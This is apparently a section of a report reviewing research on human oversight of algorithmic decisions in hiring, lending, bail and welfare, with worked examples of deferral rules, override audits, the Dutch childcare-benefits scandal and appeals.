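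Review helps when the person knows something relevant that the machine does not. In *Man and Machine*, a review of research on courts, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) write the machine's prediction as f(X), where X stands for recorded facts such as age and criminal history. They write the judge's prediction as g(X, U, ε), where U stands for relevant facts that the records omit, such as a defendant's remorse, and ε for noise, such as the judge's tiredness or the defendant's manner in court. A judge can improve on the machine only if knowing U improves the prediction more than ε and less consistent weighing of X worsen it.

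### Experiments with biased recommendations

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran a large experiment for the European Commission's research center. They began by having 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received a loan and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train systems that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" systems used gender and nationality as inputs. They strongly favored men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" systems left out both inputs. (The researchers had first tried a bias reduction toolkit, but could not get satisfactory results for gender and nationality at the same time.)

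Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose between applicants in 12 pairs. About a third decided alone, a third had advice from a fair system, and a third from a generic one. Their pay depended on how many sums the applicant they chose had solved or how much that applicant had paid back. The researchers told those with the generic system that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

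The warning did not make professionals more cautious. They were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one, and both systems changed their choices. Professionals who decided alone favored women, those who used the fair system favored neither sex, and those who used the generic system favored men. The generic system also led professionals to discriminate against Italian applicants, while the fair system did not reduce bias by nationality.

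In every group, professionals relied little on the advice. When a system graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 percent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either system. Those who had said they preferred a certain gender or nationality chose more applicants of that kind, and this effect was about equally strong whether they had a fair system, a generic one or no system. The paper's conclusion describes people following the generic system more often when it matched their preferences, as in selective adherence. The roughly equal effects fit a simpler explanation, in which the advice and the person's own preference influence the choice separately.

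Wilson and her co-authors found that people agreed with the machine much more closely. They recruited 575 people online in the United States to screen résumés for 16 occupations, and 528 provided usable data. In each scenario, participants had four minutes to choose three of five candidates for an interview. Two were White men and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic men, all with similar qualifications. The fifth was clearly unqualified, so anyone paying attention had to choose two candidates from one group and one from the other. The researchers simulated the machine's recommendations and based the moderate level of bias on how three real language models had ranked such résumés.

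The table shows how often the machine and the participants favored White candidates for the eight well-paid occupations, based on 1,526 scenarios across all 16 occupations.

| Recommendations | Machine favored White candidates | People favored White candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderate bias toward White candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Severe bias toward White candidates | 100% | 90% |
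| Moderate bias toward other candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Severe bias toward other candidates | 0% | 9% |

For low-paid occupations, people favored White candidates 85 percent of the time when the machine's recommendations always favored them, and 14 percent of the time when the recommendations never did. In some conditions, even participants who called the recommendations poor shifted their choices toward them.

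The 90 percent figure is the share of scenarios in which people chose both White candidates and one of the other two, not a selection rate. On average, White candidates had a 95 percent chance of an interview and the others had a 55 percent chance, an impact ratio of 0.58. With moderate bias, the ratio would be 0.71, still below the four-fifths threshold.

Several differences between the experiments could explain why people relied on the machine much more in Wilson's than in Gaudeul's. Wilson's candidates were about equally qualified and participants could not choose equal numbers from each group, so following the machine was an easy way to break the tie. Participants also had little time, and nobody had told them that the recommendations might be biased. Gaudeul's professionals compared applicants who differed in education, income and interview scores, and they had just stated their own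 preferences about these characteristics. Wilson and colleagues also left out scenarios in which people chose the unqualified candidate, whom the machine never recommended. This removed careless answers but also some choices that went against the machine.

Even weak reliance on a biased machine can produce a sizable gap. Suppose a machine always grades the man in each pair of applicants two points above the woman, and reviewers with no preferences of their own choose the higher-graded applicant 55 percent of the time. In 100 pairs, they will choose 55 men and 45 women. The impact ratio is 0.82, just above the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8, even though the reviewers disagree with the machine almost half the time.

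### Telling reviewers about bias

A general warning did little in Gaudeul's experiment, but more specific information might help. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026) asked 48 people without special expertise to decide whether to grant parole. Each person decided some cases alone, some with a machine's recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the machine's supposed ethnic bias. The researchers made the recommendations right half the time for every group. They compared how often each person denied parole to Black and White candidates who would not have reoffended. The average gap was 39.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 19.8 with recommendations, and 17.0 with both recommendations and charts.

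This is much weaker evidence than it seems, because people made 8 decisions alone, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts. With 8 decisions, each person's rates came from only two Black and two White candidates who would not have reoffended, so a large gap could easily arise by chance. Someone who tossed a coin for every case would treat both groups alike, yet would show an average gap of 37.5 points over 8 decisions, 27.3 over 16 and 19.6 over 32. The researchers ran a simulation beforehand and judged that the unequal numbers of decisions made no significant difference, but the coin-toss figures suggest that these unequal numbers could account for most of the improvement.

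Wilson and colleagues had some participants take a test of unconscious associations between race and status, which some companies use in bias training, before screening résumés. Taking the test first appeared to make participants choose candidates who did not fit the stereotype for a job about 13 percent more often, though none of the individual comparisons was statistically significant.

### Recruiters at Jobindex

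The most encouraging evidence comes from real recruitment in Denmark. Kaya and Bogers analyzed 58,765 vacancies that recruiters at the job portal Jobindex handled between April 2023 and July 2025. For each vacancy, a program listed 100 candidates from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. Recruiters could look through the list or skip it, and could then search the database themselves. Jobindex asked them to contact 15 to 25 people per vacancy and hid names, photographs, dates of birth and gender from the search results.

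The table shows women's chance of selection divided by men's, so 1 would mean equal chances. For the machine alone, the people selected are its top n recommendations, where n is the number of people the recruiter contacted.

| Who selected the candidates | Women's chance divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Machine alone | 0.699 |
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.813 |
| Recruiters who looked at the list, all contacts | 0.854 |
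| – contacts from the list | 0.791 |
| – contacts from their own later searches | 0.876 |

Kaya and Bogers conclude that recruiters and the machine together are fairer than either alone. The main weakness in their evidence is that recruiters decided for each vacancy whether to use the machine's list, often according to the industry and how difficult the job seemed to fill. For example, 81 percent of the electricians' CVs belong to men, so if recruiters skipped the machine's list more often for electricians, the lists they made alone would contain fewer women because of the occupation.

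The machine's recommendations suggest that something like this happened. Their ratio was 0.710 for the vacancies where recruiters looked at the list and 0.699 for all vacancies, which implies roughly 0.68 where recruiters skipped it. The machine's ratio therefore differed by about 0.03 between the two sets of vacancies before any recruiter intervened. The recruiters' ratios with and without the list differed by 0.041, so the mix of vacancies could explain much of that difference.

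A comparison within the same vacancies avoids this problem. Where recruiters looked at the list, the ratio was 0.710 among the machine's top candidates and 0.854 among the people the recruiters contacted. This is good evidence that recruiters made the machine's selection more balanced, but much weaker evidence that the machine helped recruiters.

The ratios also do not show whether equally qualified women and men had equal chances. Kaya and Bogers call their measure conditional demographic parity, but for these figures they compared everyone with an available CV, which is ordinary demographic parity. The results varied widely by field. Women with CVs in plumbing and sheet metal work were 0.66 times as likely as men in the field to be contacted, while women in hairdressing and personal care were 3.19 times as likely. More balanced lists did not seem to discourage candidates. Vacancies with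 a higher ratio had a very slightly higher share of positive replies, though Jobindex does not know who got the jobs.

### Judges and risk scores

The best-known case for machines over people concerns bail. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) compared judges' decisions to release or jail defendants before trial with a machine learning program's predictions. The judges were legally supposed to consider only the risk that a defendant would flee or commit another crime, so they and the program had the same task. Because courts assigned cases to judges at random and some judges were more lenient than others, the researchers could estimate how defendants jailed by strict judges would have behaved if released.

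In a simulation of bail decisions, following a program's risk predictions could have cut crime by up to 24.7 percent without jailing more people, or cut the number of people jailed by up to 41.9 percent without more crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities. Judges tended to release high-risk defendants whose current charge was minor and to jail low-risk defendants whose current charge was serious. The researchers also trained a program to imitate the judges, and its decisions would have led to less crime than the judges' own. The imitation smoothed out inconsistencies in the judges' decisions from case to case, so its better results suggest that judges were often reacting to noise.

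These figures describe a program that replaces judges, so they do not show what judges would do with its advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Rambachan later analyzed the same data and estimated that at least 20 percent of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Replacing judges' decisions where they made such mistakes improved results, but the benefit of replacing all decisions depended on how one weighed jail against crime.

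*Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and colleagues, 2020) reported early results from a trial in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment, a simple score based on nine factors, in randomly chosen cases. The score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions and no substantial effect on racial differences. It appeared to make the judge more lenient toward women at every level of risk and stricter toward men with high scores, which would widen an existing gap between men and women.

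*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and Imai, 2024) used the same trial and found that the score did not make decisions about cash bail more accurate. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that error rates did not change significantly for either gender or for any racial group, and that the score's recommendations would have done worse than the judges if courts had followed them automatically, because they called for cash bail too often. A sophisticated program could still do better than judges even if a simple score does worse, so a result for one does not carry over to the other.

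The trial covered 1,891 cases, and the main outcomes occurred for about 30 percent of defendants. If half the cases included the score, the margin of error for the difference in such a rate between cases with and without it would be about four percentage points, and wider for a single racial group. The trial therefore rules out large effects but not small ones.

Judges' decisions matched the score's recommendations about 70 percent of the time. A judge who never read the score would also agree with it in many cases, so this figure does not show that the score influenced them. Judges can also cite a score to defend a decision they already prefer. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025), based on interviews with judges in four large US criminal courts, found that judges invoked scores selectively in pretrial hearings to justify punitive decisions.

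In Virginia, judges' departures from a risk score's recommendations narrowed one gap and widened another. The state introduced the score in 2003 to steer low-risk people convicted of nonviolent crimes away from prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges changed their sentencing in response to the score but systematically departed from its recommendations, with no detectable gain in public safety or fall in incarceration.

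Age was one reason for these departures. The score rated young people as high-risk largely because they were young, and judges often gave them shorter sentences than the score implied. In a working paper on the same data, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. The largest change would have been a rise in the incarceration rate of defendants under 23 relative to that of older defendants. Racial disparities might also have increased slightly.

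Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that judges gave Black defendants longer sentences than the recommendations implied, which suggests bias. In the circuits that used the risk score most, Black defendants became 4 percentage points more likely to be incarcerated than comparable White defendants, and their sentences became 17 percent longer, according to the Equal Justice Initiative, an advocacy group that summarized an early draft of the study. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a separate analysis of more than 50,000 convictions in Virginia, which found much less jail time for people the software rated low-risk, but also persistent discrimination against Black defendants. Shorter sentences for low-risk people need not reduce incarceration overall, because judges also gave longer sentences to people with high scores.

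Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study of 62 judges by Angelova and colleagues, in which a minority made better decisions than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges who did better and judges who did worse both used information from outside the score, but only those who did better chose relevant facts. They were less likely to release defendants with aggravating circumstances or violent charges against an adult. Judges who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which does little to predict how a defendant will behave.

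Judges have so far shown little sign of automation bias. They often override scores, and in Virginia the score's influence declined over time. Most of this evidence comes from simple scores in a few US jurisdictions, so it may not apply to a language model that writes a persuasive argument for its recommendation.

### When hiding gender from the machine makes the gap wider

Removing a protected attribute from a model's inputs usually does little to reduce disparities, because other inputs carry the same information. *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions* (Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess, 2021) shows that it can even increase them when a biased person makes the final decision.

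Suppose a loan officer believes that men's repayment rate is 10 percentage points higher than that of women with similar finances, when the true difference is 2 points. If the bank's model ignores gender, it gives her one repayment rate for men and women together. She can use it to correct her estimate of the overall rate, but not of the difference between men and women. If the model gives separate rates, she can see that the difference is smaller than she thought.

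In a simple version of the researchers' model, the reviewer's belief after seeing separate predictions is a weighted average of her earlier belief and the true difference:

new gap = (1 − w) × believed gap + w × true gap

The weight is

w = (n/2)τ² / [σ² + (n/2)τ²]

Here n is the number of past cases, half from each group; σ² measures how much outcomes vary within a group; and τ² measures how unsure the reviewer is of her earlier belief. w is higher when there is more data or when she is less sure of that belief. If w is 0.75, the loan officer's new gap is 0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × 2, or 4 points.

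| | Model ignores gender | Model uses gender |
|---|---|---|
| Bank follows the model automatically | 0 points | 2 points |
| Loan officer decides | 10 points | 4 points |

A model that ignores gender gives the smallest gap if the bank automates the decision and the largest if the loan officer makes it. This holds only if she exaggerates a real difference and is willing to learn. If she is completely certain of her belief, w is zero and neither model helps.

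The researchers tested the idea with 1,241 participants, who made 14,248 guesses about how well people had done on a math test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, and an average score for similar people. Some saw averages that combined men and women, and they guessed that men had done better overall. Others saw separate averages for men and women, and the gap between their guesses for men and women was indistinguishable from zero. Women had actually done better, so even these participants underrated them relative to men.

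The results are preliminary. Participants who saw joint averages misjudged how education and age related to scores for each gender. This was not simple prejudice, since they rated men and women about equally when the two groups had the same mix of ages and education. Separate averages corrected the mistake, but using them in hiring or lending could count as disparate treatment.

Gillis concluded in *Regulating for “humans-in-the-loop”* (2022) that rules requiring a person to make the final decision often call for bias tests of the algorithm alone, even though the person and the algorithm together produce the decisions that affect people.

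### Where review narrowed the gap

None of these studies varied the conditions of review one at a time, so comparing them can suggest why review works in some places but cannot prove it. The reviewer's own bias is probably the most important factor. A reviewer who blends her own judgment with the machine's advice will reduce the machine's bias only if her own is smaller or runs in the opposite direction. At Jobindex, recruiters who worked alone contacted a more balanced mix of candidates than the machine recommended, even if some of that difference came from the choice of vacancies. Virginia's judges treated young people more leniently, and Black people more harshly, than they would have by following the score. In Gaudeul's experiment, the fair system corrected the professionals' preference for women.

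The studies also differed in what reviewers could see about the people they were judging. Jobindex hid names, photographs and gender from its recruiters, so a recruiter who believed that men made better managers would often not have known which candidates were men. Wilson's participants saw names and memberships of racial and ethnic organizations, and the judges who reacted differently to rich and poor defendants had read about the defendants' social background. In Gillis's example, the loan officer knows an applicant's gender but the machine does not. Hiding it from the officer too would prevent her from applying her belief directly, though a CV can still contain clues.

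Reviewers who see only the people a machine has selected cannot correct its false negatives. Participants in the hiring experiments could choose only among the candidates they were shown. Doctors who reviewed the health-care program's suggestions barely changed the share of Black patients who enrolled, and many sick Black patients had scores too low for the program to suggest them. Recruiters at Jobindex, however, could also add people the machine had missed. The candidates they found in their own searches were more balanced than those they took from its list, with a ratio of 0.876 compared with 0.791.

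Time and feedback may also matter. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio rose from 0.687 for CVs that appeared on their screens to 0.693 for those they opened and 0.813 for the people they contacted, so their selection became more balanced as they looked more closely. They also saw how candidates replied. Among recruiters who used the list, the ratio rose over the 27 months, possibly because they learned where its recommendations were weak. The professionals in Gaudeul's experiment had no such chance to learn, and complained in interviews afterward that they could not tell whether they or the machine had been right. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to overrule it.

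## Choosing which cases a person decides, and how

Most organizations can't have someone study every file, so they have to choose which cases a person will decide. They also have to choose what that person sees, how long she has and whether she can overrule the machine. These choices depend partly on whether people or machines make fewer mistakes. But many people would want a person to decide certain matters even if a machine were more accurate, while others think a machine's consistency is itself a form of fairness.

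### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) discusses an idea that legal philosophers call individual justice, which requires a decision-maker to assess each person's own circumstances instead of generalizing from similar people. No scoring model can do this. Suppose two loan applicants each missed three payments last year, one because she was in the hospital and the other because he forgot. If their records are otherwise the same, the model gives them the same score. The standard of individual fairness doesn't help, because it requires the model to treat similar people alike, and these two are identical in the data. A loan officer who calls them can learn about the hospital stay and decide that it matters, even if nobody at the bank had thought of it before.

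In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) points out that an official may also rely on statistics and that a machine may receive evidence about the individual. He finds the objection to judging people by statistics stronger when a decision blames someone for a past act. Suppose 90 percent of benefit claims that look like one woman's were fraudulent. That figure would be the same if she were honest, whereas her bank statements would probably look different. Penalties based on the figure alone would also deter fraud poorly, since honest claimants who resemble the fraudsters would face the same penalty as dishonest ones. Huq does not think this justifies a general right to a human decision, because governments mostly use machine learning to predict the future. The objection is still stronger for fraud accusations, since they are claims about the past.

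People may also want to be heard, whether or not it changes the result. Huq doubts that this requires a human decision either. An official who ranks claimants in a few minutes may humiliate or dislike them, so some people may find an impersonal machine more dignified. Being heard matters more clearly when a person has information that the records lack. Huq retells the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into it. This is an argument about accuracy, and it supports giving people a way to correct the record more than having a person make every decision.

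Another reason to have a person decide is that someone is then responsible for the decision. AlgoSoc's *Designing a ‘fair’ human-in-the-loop* (2025), a workshop report by researchers in Amsterdam and Delft, lists eight roles that organizations may expect reviewers to play, including catching errors, giving reasons, treating people with dignity, slowing the system down and answering for the decision. Someone who has to answer for a refusal has a reason to check it, and the applicant has someone to question. But organizations can abuse this role. EDPS cites the researcher Madeleine Elish, who compares such reviewers to a car's crumple zone because they absorb the blame when a system fails and so protect the system. It is fair to hold a reviewer responsible only for what she had the information, time and power to change.

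The opposing view is that justice means treating like cases alike. Sunstein (2022), in *Governing by Algorithm?*, argues that human judgment is "noisy", meaning it varies when it should not, and that algorithms prevent unequal treatment by eliminating the noise. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) gives an example. The researchers found the simple rules that best matched each judge's past decisions, then tried them on the other judges' cases. The rules that fit one judge well did not fit two of the others. The outcome of a defendant's case may therefore depend partly on which judge hears it.

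Consistency also helps people who never go to court. According to *Forks Over Knives* (2020), a study of risk assessment in criminal justice, it lets them predict how the law will treat them and plan their lives, although the law does not demand consistency at the expense of justice. The principle's weakness, as Binns explains, is that it does not specify which similarities count. A model that marks down every applicant with an employment gap is consistent, but it misjudges everyone who took time off to care for a child.

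Huq concludes that people usually need a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" more than a right to a human one. This is convincing when the prediction uses a few facts that everyone agrees are relevant. Individual justice matters more when the relevant facts vary too much to list in advance, or when the decision accuses someone of wrongdoing.

### When the machine should defer

Deferral is a rule by which the machine leaves a case to a person and gives no decision itself. If the aim is to keep the total cost of mistakes and reviews as low as possible, the machine should defer a case *x* when

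m(x) > h(x) + c

Here m(x) is the chance that the machine gets the case wrong, h(x) is the chance that the reviewer does, and c is the cost of a review divided by the cost of a mistake. If a review costs $100 and a mistake costs $2,000, c is 0.05.

Suppose a lender approves everyone who is more likely than not to repay, and both kinds of mistake cost the same. If the scores are calibrated, the machine has a 5 percent chance of being wrong about an applicant who scores 0.95 and a 40 percent chance for one who scores 0.6. If the reviewer gets 25 percent of cases wrong whatever the score, the lender should send her everyone who scores between 0.3 and 0.7, because the machine's chance of a mistake is above 0.25 + 0.05 only for these applicants.

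Real reviewers are better at some cases than at others. *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) gives the example of a program that detects skin cancer but is unreliable on melanomas without pigment. A rule based only on the program's uncertainty would send these cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at recognizing them, the program should decide. If the doctor is more biased against a group than the program is, the program should defer to the doctor less often for that group.

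Their method, learning to defer, trains a program to make predictions and to choose which cases to pass on. It needs past cases for which both the true outcome and the reviewer's decision are known. For each case, let s be 1 if the program defers and 0 if it decides, and let L(machine) and L(reviewer) be the penalties for their errors. Training looks for the predictions and the deferrals that minimize the sum, over all cases, of

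(1 − s) × L(machine) + s × [L(reviewer) + c]

An older method, rejection learning, applies the same fixed penalty to every deferral. Madras and colleagues proved that it is equivalent to learning to defer if the reviewer is equally good at every case. Developers can also add a penalty for differences between groups' error rates, measured across all final decisions, whether the program or the reviewer made them.

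The researchers tested the method on COMPAS records and on patients' health records. They had no data on real reviewers, so they trained other programs to simulate them. One simulated reviewer was accurate, one was strongly biased, and one was unreliable for a particular group (younger defendants in COMPAS, male patients in the health records). Learning to defer did better than rejection learning with all three. The unreliable reviewer was less accurate overall than the program, but the two together did better than either alone because the program kept more of the cases that the reviewer handled badly.

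These tests show that the method can work when it has good data on the reviewer, but the stand-ins had an unrealistic advantage. In the COMPAS test, they knew whether each defendant later committed a violent crime, which no judge would know and which was part of what the stand-ins were supposed to predict. A real reviewer may also change her behavior once she knows that the program sends her only certain cases, for instance by treating a deferral as a warning about the applicant. And if the program defers at different rates for different groups, a person's group helps determine whether a human decides the case.

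### How deferral can widen a gap

A simpler approach, selective classification, has the machine abstain when its confidence is low. Jones and colleagues found in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) that this can widen the accuracy gap between groups even as average accuracy improves, so the method can appear to work well if only the average is checked.

Suppose a program decides 1,000 cases in each of two groups, 800 of them with high confidence. It gets 5 percent of the high-confidence cases wrong in group A and 15 percent in group B, and 30 percent of the low-confidence cases wrong in both. Its overall error rates are then 10 percent for group A and 18 percent for group B. If a person reviews the low-confidence cases instead, the program's error rates on the cases it still decides are 5 and 15 percent. Its average error rate drops from 14 to 10 percent,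 but the gap between the groups grows from 8 to 10 percentage points. The reviewer does not see the program's high-confidence errors, of which 40 are in group A and 120 are in group B.

Jones and colleagues also found that abstaining can work well if the program is already equally accurate for each group. But they measured accuracy only on the cases the program kept, and the final gap between groups also depends on how the other cases are decided. *Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022), a review of research on deferral, notes that several later methods still ignore fairness.

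The choice of reviewer can make a large difference, as another invented example shows. Groups A and B each have 1,000 cases, with 150 uncertain cases in A and 300 in B. The machine gets 5 percent of clear cases and 40 percent of uncertain ones wrong. If it decides every case, group A has 850 × 0.05 + 150 × 0.40 = 102.5 expected errors. The table compares the machine alone with three alternatives, in each of which a different reviewer decides all the uncertain cases.

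| Who decides the uncertain cases | Errors in A | Errors in B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 102.5 | 155 | 52.5 |
| Reviewer who gets 25% wrong | 80 | 110 | 30 |
| Reviewer swayed by the machine, who gets 35% wrong | 95 | 140 | 45 |
| Reviewer who gets 25% wrong in A and 45% in B | 80 | 170 | 90 |

The reviewer who gets 25 percent wrong reduces errors in both groups and narrows the gap between them. She prevents 67.5 errors in 450 reviews, so at $100 a review, each prevented error costs about $667. The reviewer swayed by the machine prevents only 22.5 errors, at $2,000 each, so if a mistake costs the organization $2,000, it only breaks even on his reviews.

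The last reviewer increases errors in group B but lowers total errors from 257.5 to 250, so a manager who looked only at the total would think the review was working. If the machine deferred only the uncertain cases in group A, there would be 80 errors in group A and 155 in group B. That is the lowest total possible with this reviewer, and neither group is worse off than without review, but the gap between them is 75, wider than the original 52.5. Canceling the review to restore the smaller gap would be leveling down. A better solution is to find a reviewer who judges group B as accurately as group A, or to find out why group B has twice as many uncertain cases.

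Deferral also affects how long people wait. In this example, 30 percent of group B waits for a reviewer, compared with 15 percent of group A. For a loan, a more accurate answer may justify the wait. For a welfare check that involves home visits, the review itself also burdens the people being checked.

### When equally good models disagree

Another way to choose cases for review is to pick those on which two models disagree. Suppose two loan models each misjudge 400 of 2,000 applicants, and they disagree about 200. One model is right about each of these 200 people, and because the models make equally many mistakes overall, each is right about 100 of them. Either model is therefore no more accurate than a coin toss for this group, and a reviewer who is right more than half the time would improve on it. But both models are wrong about 300 of the other 1,800 applicants, and comparing the models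 cannot reveal those mistakes. A biased label would cause mistakes of this kind, because both models would learn from it.

*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) studied whether such disagreements affect the outcome when people make the final decision. The researchers worked with a highly selective US university that had stopped requiring standardized tests and wanted another signal to help admissions officers decide where to focus their attention. They trained two models to predict an applicant's chance of admission from the same inputs, one using data from a single earlier year and the other using data from two. The models were about equally accurate but gave 73 percent of applicants different scores on a ten-point scale.

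For each of 19,545 applications in 2022, the researchers chose at random which model's score the officers would see. Among the 14,305 applicants with two different scores, showing the higher one raised the chance of admission by 0.42 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.65 points. The effect did not grow steadily with the difference between the scores and was not clear in any demographic group.

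Lee and colleagues conclude that which score the officers saw largely did not affect their decisions. The experiment rules out an effect much larger than one percentage point. But only about 4 percent of these applicants got in, so an increase of one percentage point would raise an applicant's chances by about a quarter. The result is good evidence that officers did not simply follow the score, but weaker evidence that the choice of model affected no one.

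The experiment cannot show whether the officers ignored the score or used it while discounting small differences. It was probably easier for them to use their own judgment because they were experienced, they read essays and recommendation letters, and no score could admit or reject anyone by itself. The participants in Wilson's hiring experiment, by contrast, had four minutes to choose among similar candidates. Lee and colleagues did not vary these conditions, so they cannot say which ones mattered. Their experiment also does not show that the officers' decisions were fair.

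### Giving reviewers what they need

In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova (2024), cited by Lee and colleagues, people monitoring a machine were less likely to intervene on its least accurate recommendations. Organizations often expect reviewers to notice serious errors, but if this pattern is common, reviewers who choose which outputs to question will miss the cases that most need questioning. An organization can instead use a fixed rule to select cases, such as those with contradictory records or disagreement between models, and add a random sample.

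Having reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's advice can limit its influence. EDPS describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. The radiologists' accuracy fell significantly when the suggestions were wrong, regardless of experience. Judging first can reduce this effect, according to EDPS, and it also lets the organization measure it. If a reviewer's first judgments are wrong in 25 percent of uncertain cases and her final ones in 35 percent, the advice is making her decisions worse. The method takes extra time, so it does not suit emergencies.

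A reviewer's independent judgment also does little good if a machine has already shaped the material being judged. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 US recruiting professionals who used generative AI. The recruiters believed they had the final say, but AI tools were helping to define job qualifications, write interview criteria and summarize what candidates had said. A recruiter who scores a candidate independently against such criteria is still applying a standard that AI helped set. The interviews also suggested that recruiters, especially junior ones, were losing skills they would need to challenge the tools. These are self-reports from a small group, so they cannot show how often AI's influence changes who gets a job.

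Explaining a recommendation can help or harm the reviewer's decision. EDPS describes an experiment with 220 clinicians in which incorrect antidepressant recommendations led to worse choices when they came with limited, easily understood explanations. Other research has found that explanations reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is simple. The results may differ because an explanation helps only if the reviewer can check it. For example, a loan officer can check the reason "income too low" if she has the applicant's pay slips. It would also help her to know what data the machine lacked, such as last month's payments.

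Reviewers also need enough time and permission to disagree. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment offices used a program that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much support they received. Advisers could override it, but EDPS reports that they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines, and that some managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. Australia's Robodebt program compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records. Employees had formal authority over the results, but many sent out debt notices without proper review because management set targets for the number of notices.

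Experienced staff can do much better. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a child welfare hotline in which workers were less likely to follow a risk score when it was wrong, even though they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. The workers had their own information about the call and did not depend on the score to understand it.

### Feedback, second opinions and overrides

Feedback on outcomes can teach reviewers when to trust the machine, but ordinary feedback is one-sided. A loan officer finds out which of her loans went bad but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so she may learn only to refuse more often. Airport security offers a partial solution. Screening software inserts pictures of fictional weapons into X-ray images of luggage at unpredictable times and immediately shows the operator whether she caught them. A bank could similarly mix old applications with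 known outcomes into a loan officer's work, including some from people it approved at random.

A second reviewer can catch some mistakes, especially if neither knows what the other decided. But extra reviewers reduce noise better than they reduce bias. Suppose three people with the same error rates as the uneven reviewer in the earlier example judge each uncertain case independently, and the majority decides. The error rate for uncertain cases falls from 25 to 15.6 percent in group A, but only from 45 to 42.5 percent in group B, so the gap widens from 90 to about 97. In practice, colleagues trained in the same office tend to make the same mistakes, so the improvement would be smaller.

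An organization can find out whether reviewers treat groups differently by comparing how often they reverse the machine's refusals, and how often they reverse its approvals, in each group. Suppose a machine recommends refusing 200 applicants in each group, and reviewers reverse 60 of these refusals in group A and 20 in group B. Group A's applicants were three times as likely to have a refusal reversed, which the overall reversal rate of 20 percent does not show. The machine may have made more mistakes about group A. To check, the organization can have someone who does not know the applicants' groups re-examine a sample of both the reversed and the upheld refusals.

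Studies that Lee and colleagues cite show that overrides can reduce or increase racial disparities. At a child welfare agency in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, the algorithm alone would have produced a 20 percent gap between Black and White children in how often a call led to an investigation. Workers reduced that gap to 9 percent. In Kentucky, judges overrode a recommended bail default to impose harsher conditions more often for Black defendants than for comparable White ones. JDI's *Fairness in AI-Assisted Decisions* (2026), a Canadian policy brief, cautions that a wider gap after an organization adopts an algorithm does not by itself identify the source of the unfairness. An override audit can help identify it by recording the machine's recommendation and the person's decision separately.

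When nobody can check every decision, a random sample can reveal common faults but may miss those that affect a small group. If a fault affects 1 decision in 100, a sample of 300 has a 95 percent chance of including at least one example. But if a group makes up 5 percent of the cases, the sample will include only about 15 of its members, and the chance of finding a fault that affects 1 in 100 of them is 14 percent. The organization therefore needs to sample small groups more heavily. Even then, reviewers usually find the mistake only after the decision has taken effect.

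### The Dutch childcare-benefits scandal

The scandal that led to the Dutch government's resignation in 2021 shows the danger of giving reviewers a warning without reasons. The tax authority used a program to score childcare benefit applications by how likely they were to be incorrect, and officials reviewed those with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that the program treated not having Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and that officials received no information about why an application had scored highly.

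An official in this position could not tell whether a score reflected a contradictory income record or the applicant's nationality, so she had nothing specific to check and no basis for dismissing the warning. The selection rule made this worse by sending officials the applications that the program rated as most suspicious, which encouraged them to look for wrongdoing. Under deferral, a reviewer instead receives the cases in which the prediction is uncertain, and so knows that the answer is open.

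Families often had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and many could not find out what they were supposed to have done wrong. The program was only part of the cause, because the authority also applied the rules so strictly that a small paperwork error could cost a family its entire benefit. Showing officials the reasons for each score could have exposed the use of nationality, but an official who found a missing signature might still have demanded all the money back.

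### Making appeals work

To appeal, a person needs to know what to dispute. A parent can spot a wrong figure if the notice lists the income and childcare hours on record, but not if it only gives the reason as "high risk". The person who hears the appeal must be able to change the decision and should not be the one who made it. If the decision stops a family's income, the agency can keep paying until it has heard the appeal, because the family could be evicted while it waits and a late payment would not reverse that.

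Even a good appeals process can create a gap between groups, because some groups are more likely to use it. Suppose a system wrongly refuses 200 people in each group. Half of those in group A appeal, but only a fifth of those in group B do, perhaps because fewer people in group B can read the language of the notice or afford advice. If 80 percent of the appeals succeed, 120 wrong refusals remain in group A and 168 in group B. A group may therefore file few appeals because its members have trouble appealing, even if many of them were wrongly refused.

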